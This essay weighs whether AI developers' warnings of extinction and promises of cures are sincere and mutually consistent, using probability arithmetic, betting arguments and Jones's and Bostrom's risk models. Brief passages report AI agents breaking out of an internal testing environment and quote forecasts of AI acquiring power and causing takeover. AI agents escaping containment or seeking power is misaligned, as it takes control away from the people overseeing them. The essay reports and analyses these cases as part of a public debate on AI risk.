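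Many of the people with the most to gain from the AI boom don't spread fear of AI, which is evidence against the idea that fear sells it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has dismissed such fears for years. He greeted OpenAI's Astra model with the words "AGI has arrived", which makes the product sound just as powerful without suggesting that it might kill people. Huang has also quarrelled publicly with Amodei. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, Lichtenberg (2025) reported that Amodei accused Huang of an "outrageous lie" and became emotional about his own father's death. Amodei's angry denial does little to prove that he is sincere, since a good salesman would also make one.

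In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport attacks the companies without accepting the marketing theory. He is a computer scientist who doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the hazard comes from a narrow type of agent with hacking tools, few safety checks and days to run unsupervised. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents with almost no loss of expected revenue. He guesses that they continue because of an ideology in which superintelligence will "either heal the world or destroy it". If he is right, the companies are sincere about both the hope and the fear, which is part of what alarms him.

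His claim about revenue is doubtful, because customers pay for agents that can work for a long time without help, and the risky agents are partly an extension of these. But he shows that a person can think the warnings are badly wrong without thinking they are lies.

Warnings can also hurt the companies that make them. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and Newport welcomed the call. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, which both companies aim to build.

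Public warnings about AI carry a legal risk for the companies that make them. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings will make it awkward for executives to deny the danger in court.

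This reply has limits too. The lawsuit came two months after Hubinger's post, so it can't show what harm he expected the post to do, and the court may throw it out. The warnings also clearly didn't frighten off investors. A week after the suit, Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Someone who foresaw both the suit and the sale might still have chosen to use the warnings as marketing.

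### Telling sincerity from salesmanship

Sincerity and self-interest can go together, since a researcher may truly fear extinction and also own shares that rise when people are impressed by AI. The useful evidence is anything that a sincere person would be much more likely to say or do than someone who only wanted to sell. "Our technology is incredibly powerful" is no help, because both would say it. "We have no plan to make it safe" is far more informative. Suppose a worried researcher had a one-in-five chance of posting that, and a marketer had a one-in-a-hundred chance. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should then think sincerity 20 times as likely. (Both chances are invented.)

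Comparing what people say in public and in private also helps show whether the claims are marketing. If they were, people would sound more alarmed in public, but Coxon described executives toning down their language for the press. Axios says its reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly frightened. Most of those people probably own shares as well, but private conversations are a poor way to raise the share price.

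Actions that cost money are harder to fake. An employee who offers to give up their equity in return for a lower risk is saying something a salesman normally wouldn't, but they lose nothing until somebody can accept the offer. Supporting a law that would bind one's own company is better evidence. The industry's record is mixed. Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced models, while OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on their largest models. After the break-ins in July, both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. Nolan also reported that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

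The best test of whether the predictions of cures are marketing is whether they change when there is nothing to sell. If Amodei means what he told investors, he should be willing to name the results he expects by 2028 or 2030, and to publicly push the date back if they don't arrive. If he sounded more confident before a share sale and became vaguer afterwards, his forecast would look much more like advertising.

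## Whether the two beliefs are consistent

Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, raised a common complaint with Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning. He said the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI send "a contradictory message", in which AI saves the world from global warming one day and annihilates humanity the next. Jordan replied that the companies want attention and a ready-made excuse for their shareholders. His reply addresses the companies' motives, but not whether the message is contradictory.

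Saying that AI could cause human extinction and could also cure diseases is no more contradictory than saying that a coin could land heads and could also land tails. The two claims could conflict only if they included probabilities and were about the same date.

### The rule and a worked example

Take the end of 2036. Let E mean that AI has wiped out humanity by then, and let C mean that humanity is still alive and AI has provided cures for most diseases. E and C can't both be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the probability that one or other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. No probability can be higher than 1, so:

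P(E) + P(C) ≤ 1

This is a weak constraint. Someone who puts extinction at 10% can put survival with cures anywhere up to 90%.

Three numbers are enough for a complete forecast if we assume, for simplicity, that neither extinction nor the cures can happen without powerful AI. For example, there might be an 80% chance that somebody builds powerful AI in time, a 20% chance of extinction if they do, and a 70% chance of cures if they do and humanity survives.

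- Extinction: 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16
- Survival with cures: 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.448
- Neither: 1 − 0.16 − 0.448 = 0.392

So the forecast is 16% extinction, 45% survival with cures and 39% neither. About half of that 39% is the chance that nobody builds powerful AI, and the rest is the chance that somebody does, humanity survives, and most diseases remain. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects to the "binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption" because it leaves out data centres and AI weapons. She has a point, since even these numbers, which favour the extremes, leave a 39% chance of neither.

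Someone certain that powerful AI is coming would use 100% instead of 80%. That raises extinction to 20% and survival with cures to 56%, and lowers "neither" to 24%. Someone who agreed about everything else but gave powerful AI only a 10% chance would put extinction at 2% and survival with cures at 5.6%.

People who are more confident in AI progress therefore tend to have both more hope and more fear about it. People who join frontier developers are usually very confident in it, so it isn't surprising that some hold both views strongly. The same arithmetic may help explain why most respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave some probability to both extremes.

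If powerful AI is certain to arrive, then the more likely extinction is, the less likely survival with cures can be. For example, if the chance of extinction is 50%, the chance of survival with cures can't be more than 50%, so nobody can consistently be very confident of both.

### When the numbers don't add up

A person who believes there is a 25% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that humanity will survive with cures has made a mistake, because the first estimate leaves only a 75% chance that humanity will survive, with or without cures.

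The mistake is easy to make because people tend to leave out the condition. A 25% chance of extinction is consistent with a 90% chance of cures *if humanity survives*. The chance of survival with cures is then 0.75 × 0.90, or 67.5%, and the chance of survival without them is 7.5%.

Amodei comes close to this mistake. He gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and he told investors, with no such condition, that cures would come in under ten years. If the 25% had meant extinction within the same ten years, and he hadn't changed his mind, he could have been at most 75% confident in that forecast. But the 25% had no date and covered more than extinction, so the two statements don't show that he is inconsistent.

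Philosophers often use bets to show what is wrong with probabilities that don't add up. Imagine one ticket that pays $100 if AI wipes out humanity and another that pays $100 if humanity survives with cures. Someone who gives these outcomes probabilities of 25% and 90% should regard $25 as a fair price for the first ticket and $90 for the second. If they buy both, they spend $115, but at most one ticket can pay out. They lose $15 if either event happens and $115 if neither does. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch Book.

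There is an obvious snag, which is that nobody collects on extinction. A ticket that pays out when everyone is dead is worthless, whatever its buyer believes about the odds. But a bookmaker can get round this by offering different bets to the same person:

- The person *sells*, for $75, a ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives.
- The person *buys*, for $90, a ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives with cures.

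They start $15 down. If humanity survives with cures, they win $100 and owe $100, so they stay $15 down. If it survives without cures, they owe $100 and win nothing, so they lose $115 in total. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to settle the bets, but they have already lost the $15.

A person with inconsistent beliefs can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the problem with such beliefs can't be that they will lead to losses. The bets are better understood as revealing an existing fault, in this case a willingness to pay more for a bet on one kind of survival than for a bet on survival of any kind.

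The rule can also be defended without bets. *Should we agree?* (2022), a post on a philosophy blog, distinguishes betting arguments from epistemic ones, which are about how good the beliefs are in themselves. One way to judge this is by accuracy. The Brier score measures error by adding up the squared gaps between beliefs and outcomes, so a lower score is better. Suppose the person lowers each of the faulty probabilities by 7.5 points, to 17.5% and 82.5%, so that they total 100%. The table shows the score for each pair.

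| What happens | Error with 25% and 90% | Error with 17.5% and 82.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1.373 | 1.361 |
| Survival with cures | 0.073 | 0.061 |
| Neither | 0.873 | 0.711 |

The corrected pair is more accurate in every case, so the person can know that the original pair was worse without knowing what will happen.

### Cures first, catastrophe later

The rule applies to extinction and *survival* with cures. Most predictions of cures don't include survival, and AI could cure most diseases and kill everyone some years later. Someone might believe there is a 90% chance that AI will cure most diseases at some point and a 25% chance that it will eventually cause extinction. These probabilities also total 115%, but they are consistent because both events can happen. The bookmaker's first trick would fail because both tickets might win.

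However, anyone who holds both beliefs must also accept at least a 15% chance that AI cures most diseases and then causes human extinction. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 90 include the cures and 25 include extinction, so at least 15 must include both. Anyone who finds that absurd cannot consistently hold both beliefs.

The two beliefs could both be true. AI well short of superintelligence might be enough to find many cures, while Hubinger fears superintelligence itself. If superintelligence takes another fifteen years to arrive, medicine has time to benefit from AI first.

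If a fast takeoff led to extinction, it would probably do so before many people had received a cure. Fortune (2026) quoted Coxon's warning that AI systems will soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". In his account, the same systems bring the medical breakthroughs and the danger at about the same time. But even if AI revolutionised biology overnight, patients would have to wait for clinical trials, which take years, whereas a hack can succeed within hours.

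In the worked example, suppose that a quarter of the 16% chance of extinction is the chance that it happens after the cures. The chance that AI cures most diseases at some point is then about 49%, but the chance that humanity survives with the cures is still 45%. Because the cures could come before a disaster, someone can be confident in them without being confident that things will go well.

People could be permanently disempowered and still receive the cures, whichever happened first. If a developer's p(doom) includes disempowerment, it can therefore consistently add up to more than 100% with the probability they give to cures.

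### The premise that both claims share

Both extremes in the worked example depend on powerful AI, so someone who doesn't expect it will give both low probabilities. Newport is the clearest case. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if one is, many key technical innovations are still missing. He thinks just making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The companies reply that their models will work out the rest by improving themselves, which he calls a "warmed-over" version of an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s. He expects near-future harm to look more like the attack on Hugging Face than like extinction.

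If Newport's doubts reduced the chance of powerful AI from 80% to 1%, the worked example would give a 0.2% chance of extinction and a 0.6% chance of survival with cures. But his argument weakens the case for expecting cures less than the case for fearing extinction. He points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those behind the Nobel Prize-winning work on proteins, have very little to do with language models. Few people fear that a program for predicting protein shapes will take over the world, and systems like these could go on helping medicine even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

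Jordan also rejects the premise. He describes Hinton as reasoning that scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce that process in silicon. They could then make as many copies as they liked and combine what the copies learn, which would lead to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. But at least one is already routine, because AI companies run many copies of the same model at once.

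The strongest forms of this scepticism became harder to defend in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The problem was more than 160 years old. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* describes the argument that followed, in which Elon Musk declared the age of superintelligence and LeCun objected that today's systems still can't do practical things that a child learns naturally.

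LeCun's objection is fair, since mathematics is only one kind of intellectual work. But the proof makes it much harder to argue that language models can only repeat what people already know. In October, 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun makes a similar argument but excludes mathematics and software from it.

This exception matters because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. The proof is therefore better evidence that AI could soon improve itself than that it could soon cure cancer, which requires work with living cells and patients. The two predictions share a premise, but the evidence for it may support the fear of extinction more than the hope of cures.

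### Accepting only one of the claims

LeCun expects very capable AI and isn't afraid of it. He said in 2024 that human-level intelligence would arrive at some point, perhaps within the decade "if we are lucky", and that one of his motives was to speed up science and medicine. CoinGeek, citing a Financial Times interview, reports that he expects AI to surpass people in most domains and help with curing diseases. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (The "zero concerns" in the headline were about the July break-ins.)

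In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), LeCun gave two reasons for disagreeing with Hinton. He thinks language models lack the architecture that intelligent behaviour needs, and he doesn't think smarter beings necessarily take over from less smart ones. "It is not the smartest among us that is the chief," he said. In Seoul he added that AI develops gradually in many areas, so no single system will suddenly become powerful enough to rule humanity.

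LeCun's remark about chiefs is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a desire for power. Hubinger's worry is different, because an AI with no such desire could still do enormous harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal. According to Entrepreneur, LeCun responds that people will slowly and steadily design a superintelligence whose only aim is to carry out the tasks they give it. But that assumes they will solve alignment, and Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for doing so.

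LeCun's explanation of the July break-ins has a similar weakness. He says that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames leaky, badly designed test environments. Even if he is right and the agents were not rebelling, the break-ins are evidence that one of the best-funded AI companies in the world couldn't contain them.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept nearly everything LeCun hopes AI could do. In their website's answer to *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they agree that such AI could bring treatments for cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing "far faster". But they don't think waiting would lead to more deaths, because they expect a superintelligence to kill the patients it was supposed to save. Hiscott (2025) explains in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that they think losing control is the default outcome of building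 superhuman AI. They want the benefits to come after people have taken the time to build it properly.

Each of these positions fits the worked example with different numbers. The table uses invented inputs, and its first three rows repeat earlier figures.

| View | Powerful AI | Extinction, if built | Cures, if built and humanity survives | Overall: extinction | Overall: survival with cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
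| Worked example | 80% | 20% | 70% | 16% | 45% |
| Certain of powerful AI | 100% | 20% | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| Similar to Newport's | 1% | 20% | 70% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Similar to LeCun's | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 56% |
| Similar to Yudkowsky's | 80% | 95% | 70% | 76% | 3% |

Each of the five positions in the table is consistent, so consistency can't show who is right. Newport disagrees with the others about whether powerful AI is coming, while LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what will happen when it arrives. Everyone in the table could accept that a superintelligence under human control would be very good at medicine.

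### Vivid hopes and abstract fears

In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd argues that the two beliefs are incompatible at a deeper level. She draws on Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Anders thought people had become able to make things whose effects they couldn't imagine, and he called this the "Promethean gap". People could know that a weapon might kill everyone and still not feel that this was real. Mudd's example is that people can imagine one dead child, but a thousand dead children become a statistic. Nothing can show human extinction the way a photograph can show a ruined city.

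Mudd thinks AI makes the gap worse. People can picture nuclear war as a mushroom cloud, but "loss of control over superintelligence" is abstract. The benefits are much easier to picture, and she says the people accelerating AI imagine them in detail, including cured diseases, the end of work and an escape from Earth.

*Fear of AI is nothing new* quotes a 1962 passage in which Anders called the people of his time "inverted Utopians", meaning that they made things they couldn't picture, whereas ordinary utopians picture a world they can't make. By Mudd's account, AI developers are both kinds of utopian. They can picture a world without cancer but don't yet know how to bring it about, and they are building something whose worst result they can barely imagine.

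This may accurately describe how many people feel, but it doesn't show that their beliefs are inconsistent. The probability rule doesn't depend on how vivid a belief is. A smoker can know the odds of lung cancer and feel nothing about them, while looking forward intensely to a holiday. Amodei watched his father die of a disease that soon became curable, so he remembers losing someone for lack of a cure, but nobody remembers human extinction. That could make him care more about the cures without making him miscalculate the odds.

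Feeling more strongly about one outcome than the other can still distort a developer's estimates, because people may overestimate the probability of what they find easy to imagine. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents gave extinction a higher probability when the question named a cause. If cures are easier to picture than extinction, a developer's 70% for cures may be too high and their 20% for extinction too low, even though the two estimates are consistent.

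The bias could also lead people to overestimate the danger. LeCun has joked that people who fear AI have watched *The Terminator* too often, and films show murderous robots far more often than successful clinical trials. But some humans usually survive in these films, so even people who have watched many of them may never have pictured extinction.

Mudd uses "incompatible" to describe ways of imagining the end. In one of them, catastrophe might lead to something greater, such as posthumanity or even immortality, and the worst danger is moving too slowly. This creates a problem for the arithmetic because it affects which outcomes count as extinction. Someone who regards uploaded minds as the next stage of humanity might call a future with no living human bodies a triumph, while Hubinger would presumably say that AI had killed all humans. They could agree about everything that will happen and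 still give very different probabilities of extinction.

Whether a belief held without any feeling counts as a belief depends on what one means by belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's shorter account of Dutch Books uses a "behavioral interpretation", on which a person's degree of belief is the price they would pay for a bet. By that standard, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but wouldn't give up anything to reduce it to 5% may not believe the 10%. Anders would probably have said that the researcher knows the danger but can't feel it. *Welcome to the Anderscene* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024) quotes a daily exercise he proposed for this condition in 1957, which was to make "Atom" one's first thought after waking.

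Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. LeCun calls this paranoia, but even if he is right about the danger, their distress suggests that extinction is more than an abstraction to them.

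## Whether the hope of cures justifies the risk

A developer can consistently put the chance of extinction at 10% and expect cures if humanity survives, but going ahead may still be wrong. The usual defence of going ahead is that people are dying now. The Center for Humane Technology, which rejects this defence, puts it bluntly when it says that if superintelligence will cure cancer, then anyone who wants to slow it down "is essentially letting people die".

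Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Without a great advance in medicine, nearly everyone now alive will die of disease or ageing.
2. AI could prevent many of those deaths.
3. Each year of delay in building it therefore costs lives.
4. So some risk of extinction is worth accepting in order to have it sooner.

Hardly anyone disputes that most of us will die of disease or ageing, but it is very uncertain how many of these deaths AI could prevent. Delaying the AI that creates the danger would lead to more of these deaths only if the cures need that same AI. The conclusion that the hope of cures justifies "some risk" is also weak, because that risk could be one in a million. People accept a small risk of a fatal crash whenever they drive to a hospital. Defending a 10% risk would require numerical estimates of the benefits and harms.

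### What a year's delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that life without superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million deaths a year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people.

Suppose, very generously, that AI would end all deaths as soon as somebody built it. A year's delay would then cost 0.75% of the people alive. Extinction would kill all of them, so each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent, on average, to the deaths of 1% of humanity. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 points. If the risk starts at 10%, a fall to 9.2% would be enough. (The exact break-even point is 9.3%, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

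Delay would cause fewer expected deaths if the cures were less complete or less certain. The cancer row below uses Transformer's figure of 188,000 cancer deaths a week, and the percentages in the first column are invented.

| What AI would do if humanity survives | Expected deaths from a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk that would justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| End all deaths | 62 million | 0.75 points |
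| 70% chance of ending half of all deaths | 22 million | 0.26 points |
| End all cancer deaths | 10 million | 0.12 points |
| 10% chance of ending all deaths | 6 million | 0.07 points |

Slow clinical trials don't change these figures much. If a cure takes seven years to reach patients, building the AI a year later still delays the cure by a year, and the extra deaths happen later.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can make delay look easier to justify again, because most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose a cure would give each of them another 10 years on average, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person alive today, which is Bostrom's estimate of how long that person has left. A year's delay would mean losing about 620 million years of life, and extinction about 330 billion, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by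 just 0.2 percentage points. But if AI also reversed ageing, an 85-year-old and a child would both have centuries left to live. Each death during the delay would then take away as many years as each death in the extinction, and the delay would again have to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### Jones's model

AI might also make people much richer, and economists have a standard way of weighing wealth against the risk of death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied it to AI after watching developers such as Altman struggle with this dilemma. The result surprised him, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*.

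Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures how good a year of life is with this utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is what a person consumes in a year, and being dead has a utility of zero. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. The number γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and utility grows without limit as consumption rises. If γ is more than 1, utility can never rise above ū.

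Jones chooses ū so that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year ($250,000 against $40,000). If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, ū is 7. A year of life today then scores 6, and infinite wealth could only raise the score to 7, so few people would take a large risk of death to get it.

He then imagines a single choice. Society can do without AI, or adopt it and raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, with some chance that everyone dies immediately. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which both options have the same expected value:

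Highest acceptable risk = 1 − (value without AI ÷ value with AI if humanity survives)

The table shows the results for two cases. In the first, AI only makes people richer. In the second, it also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | AI brings growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
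| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If there is no growth, and people have a fixed chance of dying each year and care slightly less about each later year, their future is worth one year's value divided by the sum of the death rate and the discount rate. With Jones's effective discount rate of 1% and a death rate of 1%, the future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 good years. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so longer life alone would justify an extinction risk of up to 25%. Growth raises that limit by a few percentage points.

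Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is well above 4.9%, so in this model, with γ at 2, wealth alone doesn't justify a risk that high. The prospect of longer life might, even if unlikely, because a one-in-six chance that AI halves the death rate would make a 10% risk acceptable.

Jones doesn't offer any of this as a verdict on AI. In a simpler version of the model, he tries two yearly extinction risks that he calls "completely made up". With γ at 1 and a risk of 1% a year, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and become 55 times richer. With a risk of 2% a year, the best choice is not to use it at all. No estimate of extinction risk is precise enough to distinguish 1% a year from 2%.

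### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom accepts far higher risks. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during the operation but will certainly die without it. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some critics use.

He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, here the people already alive. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average if:

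(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit also depends on caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, it drops to 44%.

An average of this kind is the same for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for centuries. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that his "doom" figure could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Jones makes the same simplification but notes that many people instinctively see extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

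Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the danger. His simplest formula for the best delay, in years, is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research lowers that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Under the formula, it is best to keep waiting as long as another year of safety research saves more people than die in that year.

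If the risk of extinction is 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting one year lowers it by one percentage point. Bostrom sets the death rate at 2.5% a year, so waiting would lose more lives than it saves, and under the formula the best choice is to launch the AI immediately.

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is more than three times the world's actual rate. He assumes that people with an average of 40 years left have a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. Among 8.3 billion people, that would mean over 200 million deaths a year, while his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away. His assumption matters little when the alternative is never having superintelligence, but it makes a short delay look much deadlier than it is. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same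 formula gives a wait of nearly five years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

Five years is still a modest delay, and Bostrom usually recommends modest delays. In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours finishing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes that developers can contain a dangerous system while they study it, but OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal testing environment in July.

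In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the position of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader expected people to use the surgery metaphor as a vague argument for speed, even though the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, says that the person-affecting view isn't the one he would endorse all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. In his introduction to the online version, Bostrom also warns that choosing the best timeline would require weighing other important factors.

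### Faster or slower

Bostrom's 97% and Jones's 29% both come from comparing AI now with no AI ever, a choice that almost nobody is proposing. Even Yudkowsky and Soares want the benefits eventually. Waiting could make sense if it lowered the risk, just as a patient who would accept a 10% risk of dying in surgery rather than go without it might sensibly wait two years for a surgeon who could halve that risk.

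Amodei also rejects both extremes, writing in his September essay that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, while building it too fast is reckless. He has personal reasons to want cures quickly, having lost his father and survived an early-stage cancer that he says would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Yet he called for slower progress. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to* (2026) quotes his view that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

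Amodei didn't put a number on "greatly", and "seriously wrong" covers more than extinction. But if two more years would halve a 10% chance of extinction, waiting would save 5% of humanity on average, or about 415 million people. The delay would lead to at most 124 million deaths, even if AI would otherwise have ended all deaths immediately. Anyone who put the original risk above about 3% would have reason to wait. If Amodei is even roughly right about what two years could do, concern for people who are dying now is a reason to slow down.

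Longer delays are harder to justify in this way. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview, describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and superintelligence arrives in 2040. If it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, up to 7.5% of the people alive would die during the delay, at today's death rate. To justify the delay, someone who thought the risk was 10% would need the extra decade to bring it below 2.7%, while someone who thought it was 50% would only need it to fall below 46%. People who agree that existing lives are what matters can therefore disagree about a ten-year delay because they differ on how large the risk is or how much alignment research would achieve in that time.

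Small modelling choices also greatly affect the results. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to cover pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had missed the best solutions. With the new code, some pause was optimal in cases where the published table had none.

Bostrom worries instead that a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and make progress more explosive afterward. He also fears that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban, because people are always tempted to put off a frightening decision for one more year.

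These are good reasons to be careful about how to slow down, and they could outweigh the benefit of a badly designed pause. But if a well-designed delay is available, they don't support taking the present risk for the sake of cures. The break-even calculation also gives a reason to end the delay eventually. In the earlier example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 6%, because another year of research would then save fewer people than would die during that year.

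### A patient who would wait

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has a lot to gain from a cure for cancer. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raised her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Around that time she met Amodei, then a researcher working on early cancer detection, and he became her mentor. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that she is now 35 and that surgeons recently removed her ovaries, which caused immediate menopause and ended her ability to have children naturally. Her mother, who carries the same mutation, was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45.

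Pierson nevertheless hopes for delays in building superhuman AI. Transformer quotes her as writing, "I will wait a little longer for a cure", even if this means losing her fertility and living with the risk of cancer.

One reason is that she doubts AI will cure cancer soon, partly because the data are so slow to collect. She would welcome more powerful AI if a cure were its only result, but she thinks developers are moving too fast to ensure that its many other effects are good. She also thinks scientists have yet to take full advantage of the AI they already have, such as AlphaFold, programs that match or beat radiologists at reading many kinds of image, and chatbots that help with research. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, but now they describe what they want in plain English.

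If narrower or existing AI could produce many of the cures, far fewer people would die because superintelligence was delayed. Suppose superintelligence would end half of all deaths, but existing kinds of AI would prevent half of those deaths during the delay. A year's delay would then lead to about 16 million extra deaths instead of 31 million, and reducing extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points would justify the delay. Even Javorsky, in *AI vs Cancer*, accepts that AI speeds up some cancer research.

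Nobody knows how much AI can do to cure disease if it stays narrower. Perhaps it can design molecules but can't work out which ones a patient needs, so the hardest diseases will have to wait for something like Amodei's virtual biologist. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach the whole world. But a superintelligence's cures would have to do the same, so treatments that entered trials earlier would have a head start.

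Bostrom also shows how much a medical breakthrough from any source could change the best time to develop superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. Medical progress with safer tools is therefore a reason to be more patient about developing superintelligence.

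Pierson gives an example of how AI's dangers can hold back medical research. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it temporarily blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology because it feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons. She says this made Fable 5 far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days later Anthropic withdrew the model entirely, after a government order barred foreign nationals from using it. Better safeguards might have given researchers a more capable model sooner.

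### The people who never agreed

Pierson can choose to wait for her own cure, but she can't make that choice for a stranger with six months to live. A developer can't accept a 10% risk of death on that stranger's behalf either. Passengers who heard the warning in Axios's Boeing comparison could refuse to fly, but nobody can opt out of the risk when a company builds superintelligence.

This objection would hold even if the odds were favourable. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without permission wrongs that person, even if the operation is likely to help and succeeds. So even if superintelligence would raise everyone's life expectancy, it doesn't follow that a private company may impose the risk.

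The best reply to the demand for unanimous consent is that delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it. If governments banned advanced AI for ten years, people would die of diseases that it might have cured. Whatever society does, some people will bear a risk they didn't choose, so unanimous consent can't be the standard.

That is true, but it doesn't make the two cases equal. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and a developer whose system wiped out humanity would have killed everyone. Building superintelligence also adds a new danger, while delay leaves people with one they already faced. And societies that can't get everyone's consent can still make binding decisions through elections and laws, which at least let people object and remove those who decide badly. The objection is strongest against letting a few companies decide and weaker against a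 democratic decision to accept the same risk, although voters in one country would still be risking the lives of people in others.

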